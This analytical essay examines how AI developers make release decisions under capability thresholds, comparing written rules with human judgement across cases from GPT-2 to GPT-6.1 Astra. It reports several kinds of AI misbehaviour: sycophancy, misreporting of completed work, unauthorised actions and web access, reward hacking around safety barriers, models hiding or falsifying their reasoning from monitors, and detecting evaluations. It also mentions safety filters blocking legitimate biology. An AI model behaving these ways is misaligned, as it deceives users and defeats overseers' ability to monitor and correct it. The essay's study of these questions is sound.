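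On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. A day earlier it had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But the decision now depends on a forecast of AI progress, and people have a poor record of forecasting it.

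Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice and then declared that it had crossed it. The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that the company rewrites each threshold to keep it out of reach.

### Unclear results at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have handled the same uncertainty in much the same way. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests. If a model reaches preset scores that suggest it may have reached a threshold, the company can follow up with slower and more careful work, such as trials with experts. An internal safety group then reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

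In its tests, Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, so that a model should set off the alert before it becomes dangerous. The company reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards while it continued to assess the model.

All three companies have therefore treated possibly dangerous models as dangerous, at least for biology. The food port arithmetic supports this. If wrongly clearing a model did 20 times as much harm as wrongly restricting it, restricting it would be justified once the probability that it was dangerous exceeded about 5%. A developer doesn't need to know the exact probability to see that it is above 5%.

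Precaution has drawbacks, though they can shrink over time. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked a good deal of legitimate biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. A filter that annoys some biologists is a fairly mild response to an uncertain test. A halt is far more disruptive, so a developer required to halt will want much better evidence than ambiguous test results can supply.

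### How predictable the pace was

The speed of AI progress is only partly to blame for this, because much of it was predictable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and a developer could have used this trend to plan. At that rate, a test that can separate models across a range of 20 points will last about 17 months. The results of a six-month laboratory study will describe a model about seven points behind the best one available when the study ends.

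Neither figure depends on predicting a particular breakthrough. A company that knew both in 2024 could have started work on replacement tests well before the old ones saturated and planned its laboratory studies as a series instead of one at a time.

Progress was uneven, however. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which was ahead of the earlier trend and five points above the previous record, a gain equal to about four months' growth at the old pace. Anthropic's own version of the index had already shown progress speeding up in April, when the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the researchers divided the period. The range is wide partly because few tests are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability accurately. Saturation therefore makes it harder to measure the pace of progress as well as the danger of a single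 model.

A general index also can't show when a model will reach a particular threshold, since nobody knows which score corresponds to useful help with a weapon. The virology trial is closer to the danger, but its forecasts vary widely with the model used as the starting point. The average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3 in the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At that rate, the average would pass Anthropic's mark of 1.8 in about two more months. It would take about eight and a half months at the rate measured from Opus 4.5, which was released nearly four and a half months before Mythos Preview.

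A developer can also fix the mismatch by releasing models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legal limits on the pace of AI development and writes that "now everything is happening faster" (Amodei, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

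### Changed conditions, failed measurement and vague wording

The reasoning behind the biological threshold is as good as it was in 2023. A model that can help an untrained person make a weapon still needs strong safeguards, and rapid progress has not weakened that link. Google Flu Trends failed because searches stopped indicating flu as they once had. The equivalent here would be that dangerous models no longer needed safeguards, which nobody claims. Critics who say that a rule has lost its basis usually mean that conditions have changed, and since 2023 they have. Language models were then little more than chat programs. Now they browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, so a test of chat answers misses much of what they can do. Competition and politics have changed as well.

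More of the trouble comes from poor measurement. Tests saturate, trials are small, laboratory studies finish too late, and models can recognise when they are being evaluated. These problems don't undermine the threshold itself, but they make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Rapid progress makes most of them worse, and better or faster tests would help with all of them. Handing the decision to an expert doesn't solve this, because the expert has to rely on the same poor measurements. It may help if the expert also has other evidence, such as impressions from months of daily work with the model, but nobody knows how accurate such impressions are.

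The remaining problems were there from the start. Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023, and its techniques could not support the sixfold buffer even when models were much weaker. In 2024 it demoted an early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, to a checkpoint. It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for the stricter safeguards. The phrase "significantly help" would have been just as vague if AI had stopped improving, but faster progress meant that somebody had to decide sooner what it meant.

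The thresholds are now worded more clearly, but there is still no clear test for whether a model has crossed one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, quotes the results of a biological-risk trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but objects that the company hasn't explained what score would have crossed it.

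## Release decisions in which judgement departed from the rule or the metrics

A developer still has to decide whether to release a model when tests don't settle whether it is dangerous. Several times since 2019, people at AI companies have had reasons to be more cautious than any written rule or favourable test score called for. The companies usually acted on these reasons, but OpenAI once relied on the test scores instead.

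None of these decisions strictly overrode a rule. Safety frameworks don't oblige anyone to release a model, so a company that is more careful than its policy requires hasn't broken the policy. One can still compare what the rule or the scores indicated with what people decided.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. OpenAI had no safety framework then, and AI researchers often published their models alongside their papers. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." In what it called a staged release, OpenAI first published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million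 parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

The caution looks unnecessary in hindsight. When OpenAI published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay did not keep the technology from anyone with a modest budget. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless and says the worry sounds funny now, but thinks it was highly reasonable at the time.

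Anyone could read a few samples and see that GPT-2 wrote fluently. The inference that this would lead to a flood of convincing propaganda was weaker. It depended on whether propagandists were short of writers, how readers would react and how well websites could filter the text, and there were no past cases to learn from. By Meehl's standards, GPT-2's fluency was an objective fact, but its effect was neither strong nor well established.

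One advantage of staged release over withholding the model was that OpenAI could look for misuse of one version before publishing the next. A harmless small model doesn't prove that a larger one is harmless, but it provides more evidence than a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake of this kind was, by contrast, to trust the metrics over human judgement. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it.

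ChatGPT then began to flatter people and agree with them excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after launching it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that releasing it had been the wrong decision, and that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy before the launch.

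One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial also measured what people liked, so its good result was poor evidence against this fault.

The testers' impression was much weaker evidence than a broken leg, because people can disagree about whether a chatbot seems slightly off, and nobody knew how often such impressions came before real trouble. But a weak signal can justify a delay even when it doesn't justify predicting a disaster. Suppose that 3% of updates have a serious fault, and testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one. Their unease raises the chance of a fault to only about 8.5%, so the update is still very probably fine. But if a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, waiting is worthwhile, because 8.5% is above the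 break-even point of about 4.8%, the same as at the food port.

OpenAI responded by revising its launch process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, so that its metrics would cover what they had missed. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when staff couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. This gives testers' impressions a formal role. Whether that improves decisions depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that are fine, which we can't learn from one famous case in which they were right.

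### Claude Opus 4

Four weeks after the GPT-4o launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on its stricter safeguards against biological weapons. According to the model's system card, people who used it to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as well as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that the added risk would become significant at around a fivefold improvement, so on that number alone it could have argued that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. But its staff judged that they could no longer rule out the danger as clearly as they had for earlier models. They released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the stricter safeguards.

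The decision was closer to an application of the rule than a departure from it. The policy then in force put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. People judged whether the reassuring evidence was good enough, and no single fact settled that question.

Anthropic kept the safeguards on its most capable later models, but it is still unknown whether Opus 4 had the dangerous ability. If it didn't, the mistake led to some extra engineering and to the filters blocking some harmless questions.

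### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, and it explained in a footnote to the system card that the decision didn't stem from any requirement of its policy. Anthropic concluded in the system card that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty.

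Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

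This fact comes closest to a broken leg of all the deciding facts in these cases. The company that makes the targeted software can check whether an attack program gets into a computer, and we need no doubtful theory to expect that criminals will use working attacks if somebody supplies them. But the harm would depend on how quickly companies repaired their software, what safeguards came with the model, and whether attackers could get similar help elsewhere.

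A broken leg is rare, however, whereas every later model of similar strength is likely to be good at hacking, so the rule should cover it. Mowshowitz is alarmed that the newly rewritten policy failed to flag the danger, but reassured that Anthropic held the model back anyway. He had worried earlier that hacking wasn't a major category in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic issued that version in February 2026, the month its staff began using Mythos Preview widely, so he thinks the company should have known better.

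OpenAI did have a threshold for hacking, and a few months later it made a similar decision under that rule. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, and The Next Web (2026) reports that this led the company to slow the release. The deployed version refuses to write programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and businesses can't use it until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests. Both companies restricted dangerous hacking help while giving defenders better access, but only OpenAI's written policy had identified hacking ability as a reason to do so.

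Some people questioned Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. Mowshowitz believes the company, because it had publicly identified many bugs and persuaded some of the biggest technology and cybersecurity firms to cooperate, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. This is good evidence that the attacks were real, but it doesn't measure how much more harm attackers could have done with the model than with their existing tools.

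On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had therefore withheld this level of ability from the public only until it could restrict the most dangerous uses. The later release doesn't show whether the April decision was right, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without such safeguards.

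Anthropic had made another judgement call about the same model in February. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely. The model passed. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions and problems it had found in its own safety processes. A short review can easily miss rare behaviour. For example, if a model does something reckless in one task out of 10,000, a review of 5,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of missing it.

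### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain told Zeff (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

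News reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or postponed it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release. The two descriptions are compatible because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would use the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6 (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

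The company had separately paused the training of its most advanced models the week before. Beaumont reports that it did so after disclosing cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

Unlike in the Mythos Preview case, some of OpenAI's measurements supported holding GPT-6.1 Astra back. The capability results supported a launch, but the tests of alignment, meaning how well the model does what people would want, did not. Researchers who raised concerns gave more weight to the alignment results. That still took judgement, because somebody had to decide how much dishonesty was too much to accept in exchange for a more useful product.

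Outsiders couldn't tell what threshold OpenAI had applied. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by the two failings. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision but noted that the available information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI can measure how often a model misreports its actions in a test, so the deciding fact is fairly objective, but how strongly that rate predicts harm outside the test is much less clear.

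The comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is also hard to interpret. OpenAI said when it released Astra that the model was better than an earlier one at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day OpenAI cancelled the launch of Astra's successor, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson notes that Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. A rule of never releasing anything worse than the last model gives limited protection if the last model was unsafe.

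OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's findings that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions resemble one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them.

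Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the similar alignment scores. He expects tests to become more misleading over time and keeping models safe to become harder, so he thinks a lack of improvement amounts to falling behind. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, or whether OpenAI judged the remaining faults differently the second time.

### Employees' doubts about stronger models

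Two months after OpenAI cancelled that launch, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a much broader worry. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told the news site Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

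Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests. According to the sources, more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety barriers. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

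OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It pointed out that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Anthropic's point about internal use seems right, since Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking incidents to unreleased models, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Six days after the article, reports appeared that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models.

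The employees' doubts deserve weight because they have worked with models that outsiders can't examine, but it is hard to know how much weight. Mills's "many" could be a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who speak to a reporter about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. The employees are also judging releases that haven't happened, so there are no outcomes to compare with their forecasts.

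### Why these cases give no success rate

Five release decisions are too few to estimate how often judgement is right when it disagrees with the rule or the scores. Even if somebody could grade all five, and people had judged four correctly, a 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 28% to 99%, so they could be wrong in most such disagreements or in almost none.

The cases are not a random sample either. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o became famous because the update went badly. Selecting cases this way can make testers look reliable even if they have no skill. Suppose a company launches 100 updates, ten of them faulty, and its unskilled testers object to a fifth of them, including two of the faulty ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. If journalists write only about the two faulty updates that were launched despite a warning, readers will conclude that the testers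 were right both times and won't hear about the 18 false alarms.

Companies also choose what to announce. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to explain why they were holding back a model that people were expecting or that had unusual abilities. A company has much less reason to publicise a launch that went ahead over its researchers' objections. There is no well-known case of a developer releasing a model that it should have held back under its own framework, but this is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

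The hardest problem is that nobody can observe a harm that a decision prevented. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If it is, an unrestricted release has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster within a year, and restrictions prevent nine in ten of those disasters. The developer restricts the model, and a year passes without a disaster. The chance that the model was dangerous falls only from 30% to 29.6%, because a year without a disaster was very likely whether or not the model was dangerous. Even after an unrestricted release, a year without a disaster would have lowered the chance only to about 25.5%.

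Wrongly releasing a model is easier to detect than wrongly withholding one. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. If Anthropic was wrong to withhold Mythos Preview, the main victims were people who would have done useful work with it, and they may never know what they missed. Parole boards likewise can't see how the prisoners they keep inside would have behaved if released. GPT-2 is a partial exception because OpenAI eventually released the full model. But websites and researchers had had nine months to prepare by then, so the release didn't show exactly what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February 2019.

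The table compares the five decisions and what is known about their results.

| Decision | Rule or metrics | What people judged | Direction | Deciding fact, by Meehl's conditions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No safety framework; researchers often published their models | People might misuse it to produce fake text in bulk | Towards caution | Fluent writing: easy to check, but its effect was a guess | Full release after nine months; no strong evidence of misuse by then |
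| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good automated tests and user trial | Some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI followed the metrics | A vague impression: met none of the conditions clearly | Withdrawal began after three days; OpenAI revised its launch process |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | One trial result below the level of significant risk; policy required proof of a safe distance | Staff could no longer rule out the danger | Towards caution, as the policy required | No single decisive fact | Safeguards stayed on; nobody knows whether this model needed them |
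| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold it | Its hacking ability was too dangerous for general release | Towards caution | Working attacks: easy to check and plainly harmful, but the scale of harm depended on defences | Limited access, then a similar model with safeguards in June |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Better capability results, worse alignment results | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions outweighed the gains | Towards caution, in line with the alignment tests | Measurable in tests, but the link to real harm was uncertain | Release cancelled; successor released in November with some reporting faults |

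## Are AI release decisions an exception domain?

A company makes an exception when it holds back one model that its policy would have let it release. A much broader claim is that AI changes too fast for any rule written in advance, so judgement should normally prevail in release decisions. Release decisions would then be an exception domain, a field in which people don't need a special reason to depart from the rule.

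The argument for this needs four premises:

1. Developers wrote their capability thresholds for conditions that no longer hold.
2. The thresholds now give wrong answers often enough for overrides to pay.
3. The people who decide can see these errors from plain facts or a well-tested theory.
4. Their own interests don't bend their judgement.

Two of these are about the rule, and two are about the people who would replace it. The argument works only if all four hold, because people might make even worse decisions than a bad rule would.

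### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it set off the fullest public argument so far about how tightly a developer should bind itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he was partly criticising his own design. He argues that binding promises are hard to get right in a field that changes this quickly, not that judgement should always prevail. A promise based on good predictions makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on bad predictions makes it harder to do the right thing.

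Karnofsky's main example is model theft. People understood the old policy to mean that, at the next capability levels, Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought those levels could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He thought a pause by one company would be a mistake, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. Anthropic also couldn't yet prove that its models were dangerous, so the pause would have looked like a false alarm.

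Karnofsky reports that the rule did harm even before it applied. The distant target gave staff little to work towards, so they could only try long shots or improve security bit by bit. He also worries that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success, the filters against biological misuse. Anthropic needed help from many teams with other priorities to make the filters work, and a published requirement got those teams to cooperate. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. His evidence therefore supports rules with ambitious but achievable targets rather than free judgement.

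### The critics' reply

The critics accept more of this than one might expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Habryka objects that the company let people believe the policy was binding and benefited from that belief. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that Anthropic had bound itself in advance. In an earlier exchange, a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they could never move.

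The complaint about trust rests on the logic that a promise matters only when the person who made it would rather not keep it. If Anthropic can drop its promise to pause once it thinks pausing is unwise, it will pause only when it thinks pausing is wise, as a company with no policy would. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has only statements of intent, not commitments, and that outsiders must decide how far to trust its leaders. He credits the company for admitting this before a particular model forced it to.

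The point is slightly overstated, because a promise that a company can break still has some force if breaking it harms the company. Karnofsky expects staff to keep working towards published goals to avoid embarrassment and annoyed managers. Suppose breaking a promise would do a company 10 units of harm by damaging its reputation. The company would then take a promised precaution that does it 8 units of harm, but not a pause that does it 100. On this view, flexible commitments work for precautions that burden the company little and fail for the most burdensome one, a long halt.

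Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. The company has slowed down several times since. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also paused general releases until its misuse filters improved.

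Investors don't seem to have found the November delay costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, but he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate.

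These delays are evidence that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to, but Amodei presented the training delay as a proactive choice, so they are poor evidence that the policy caused the slowdown. That fits what Karnofsky wrote in February, that he didn't believe a policy like this would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own.

### A mixed verdict

GovAI published an assessment in which researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund gave their own views. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use an escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly replace the promise with something else. They preferred the third option.

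Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced. Anthropic still sets those goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest some promises it could easily have made unconditionally, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. A company can keep promises like these no matter how wrong its forecasts of AI progress are.

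### Whether conditions changed or the rule was always flawed

Models have gained new abilities since 2023, and tests no longer distinguish between them, so the first premise is partly true. But neither side of the dispute relies on it much. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that Anthropic had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. Habryka thinks the company should never have published the original policy. If they are right, the old policy was more like a badly designed sepsis score than one that the pandemic made outdated.

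Political conditions changed twice. The February revision assumed few people in power wanted to slow AI down, but by September Amodei himself was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The same month, the White House agreed voluntary commitments with leading developers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections and a new Democratic majority in Congress whose House leader had promised to make regulation a top priority.

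The political judgement behind version 3.0 therefore looked dated within nine months. This is a problem for the argument that rapid change is a reason to prefer judgement, because judgements about AI go out of date too.

### What it takes to lift a hold

Nobody can measure how often the thresholds are wrong, since there are hardly any outcomes to compare them with. But we can ask how often they would have to be wrong to justify overriding them. Suppose a rule holds back 100 models, 80 of which are harmless, and releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one.

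Following the rule leads to a loss of 80 units, one for each harmless model held back. A perceptive official might release half of the harmless models and only one of the 20 dangerous ones. Her loss would be 60, with 40 for the harmless models she still holds and 20 for the dangerous one she releases. An official who is slightly too keen to release might release 56 of the harmless models and four of the dangerous ones. His loss would be 104, with 24 for the harmless models he still holds and 80 for the dangerous ones he releases, which is worse than never overriding the rule.

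To do better than break even, an official must be more than five times as likely to lift the hold on a harmless model as on a dangerous one, even though the rule is usually wrong. Holding a model that the rule would release is much easier to justify. It would become about as hard only if 99% of the models the rule releases were harmless.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 20. If releasing a dangerous model were only twice as bad as a needless delay, the required ratio would be 0.5, and the company should release all 100. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the ratio would be 250. Delay can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei gives this as one reason he feels that AI is urgent. But he still argues for slowing down, and somebody who thinks a release could cause a catastrophe can hardly rate it as only about twice as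 bad as a needless delay.

The second premise could therefore be true without justifying overrides towards release. Frequent errors lower the standard the official has to meet, but she still needs to be good at telling the cases apart.

### What decision-makers can see

Karnofsky has a private list of circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own. He didn't turn it into a commitment because he has very little confidence that anyone could state those circumstances precisely enough. He says much depends on the political environment and on whom the evidence of danger would convince.

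The political environment is close to the opposite of a broken leg. Two well-informed people can easily disagree about it, its effect depends on everything else going on, and no well-tested theory connects it to the result of a pause. Karnofsky may still be able to recognise the right moment when it comes, but there is no record of such judgements to check.

AI testing does turn up plain facts, but they mostly count against release. One working attack on a real operating system proves that a model can write such attacks, but no single observation proves that it can't, because it might succeed with another prompt, better tools or more attempts. Someone who wants to override a rule towards caution can therefore hope to find a decisive fact, while the case for overriding it towards release usually has to rest on the absence of one.

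An exception would arise if a model crossed a threshold on a test and engineers then discovered that the answers had leaked into its training data. Anyone could check the leak, and it would plainly undermine the score. But the natural response would be to repeat the test with new questions, which takes days or weeks, so there would be little reason to override the threshold in the meantime.

The first and third premises are also in tension. The more the world has changed since a developer wrote its thresholds, the less its staff can rely on experience from before the change, and they have no well-tested theory to use instead.

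### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky's own account counts against the fourth premise. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but people under pressure are badly placed to judge that, and outsiders can't check.

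The pressure need not involve dishonesty. In the example of the 100 models, the official who did harm freed 70% of the harmless ones instead of 50%, and 20% of the dangerous ones instead of 5%. An official who wanted good news could become that much more lenient while sincerely weighing each case.

Karnofsky instead concludes that the harsh penalty was distorting the assessment. A company can more easily report a danger if it doesn't have to stop when it finds one. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its threshold for AI research is consistent with this. But a critic can answer that the declaration was easy to make because it had few consequences. According to GovAI, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its own safety roadmap when it reaches that threshold. Removing the penalty probably makes companies assess danger more honestly, but it also means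 that less happens when they find it.

Karnofsky's account is a reason against giving the same people free judgement. If a company's interests can bias its reading of a fairly specific threshold, they can bias its overall impression of whether a model is safe at least as easily. Those interests don't always favour release, since a harmful launch can damage the company's reputation and a delay can please investors. But a decision-maker who will profit from a launch still has a stake in the answer, unlike a sociologist predicting cinema trips.

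### Clauses about competitors

Several safety frameworks have allowed a developer to relax its safeguards if its rivals are less careful. According to GovAI, the clause in the first version of Anthropic's policy applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, as Mowshowitz quotes the policy, "because the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, under which the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment.

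Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Version 3.0 begins with weaker requirements for future models, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards where it can do so at a similar cost. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on how little risk Anthropic would add, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the published risk report.

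The reasoning is sound for a single company. Suppose a criminal group has a 10% chance of building a weapon with help from one unguarded model, and an 11% chance with help from two. The second developer's safeguards would prevent only one percentage point of risk, while the first developer's would have prevented ten. But every company after the first can use this argument, so a single careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

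The words "about to pass" weaken the clause further, because they let a company act on a forecast about its rivals. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have and, to a significant extent, what their models can do. Suppose a company watches four careful rivals and, for each one, has a 15% chance of wrongly concluding that it is about to cross a threshold without safeguards. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. A model that a rival has already released without safeguards is much better evidence, because anyone can test it. A clause limited to such cases would at least depend on a fact that outsiders could check.

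### A field made of exceptions

Even a defender who established all four premises would face a conceptual problem. The broken leg is an exception because the sociologist's equation is usually right. If she moved to a hospital ward where 95 of the 100 patients had broken legs, she would replace the equation with a prediction that everybody stays in, rather than make 95 separate exceptions. This crude new rule would be right about 95% of the time.

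If most release decisions were exceptions to the thresholds, that would likewise mean developers lacked a working rule. Lacking a rule is a real problem, but it isn't a broken-leg exception or evidence that judgement does well. The argument is based on comparing judgement only with the existing thresholds, when better ones might be possible.

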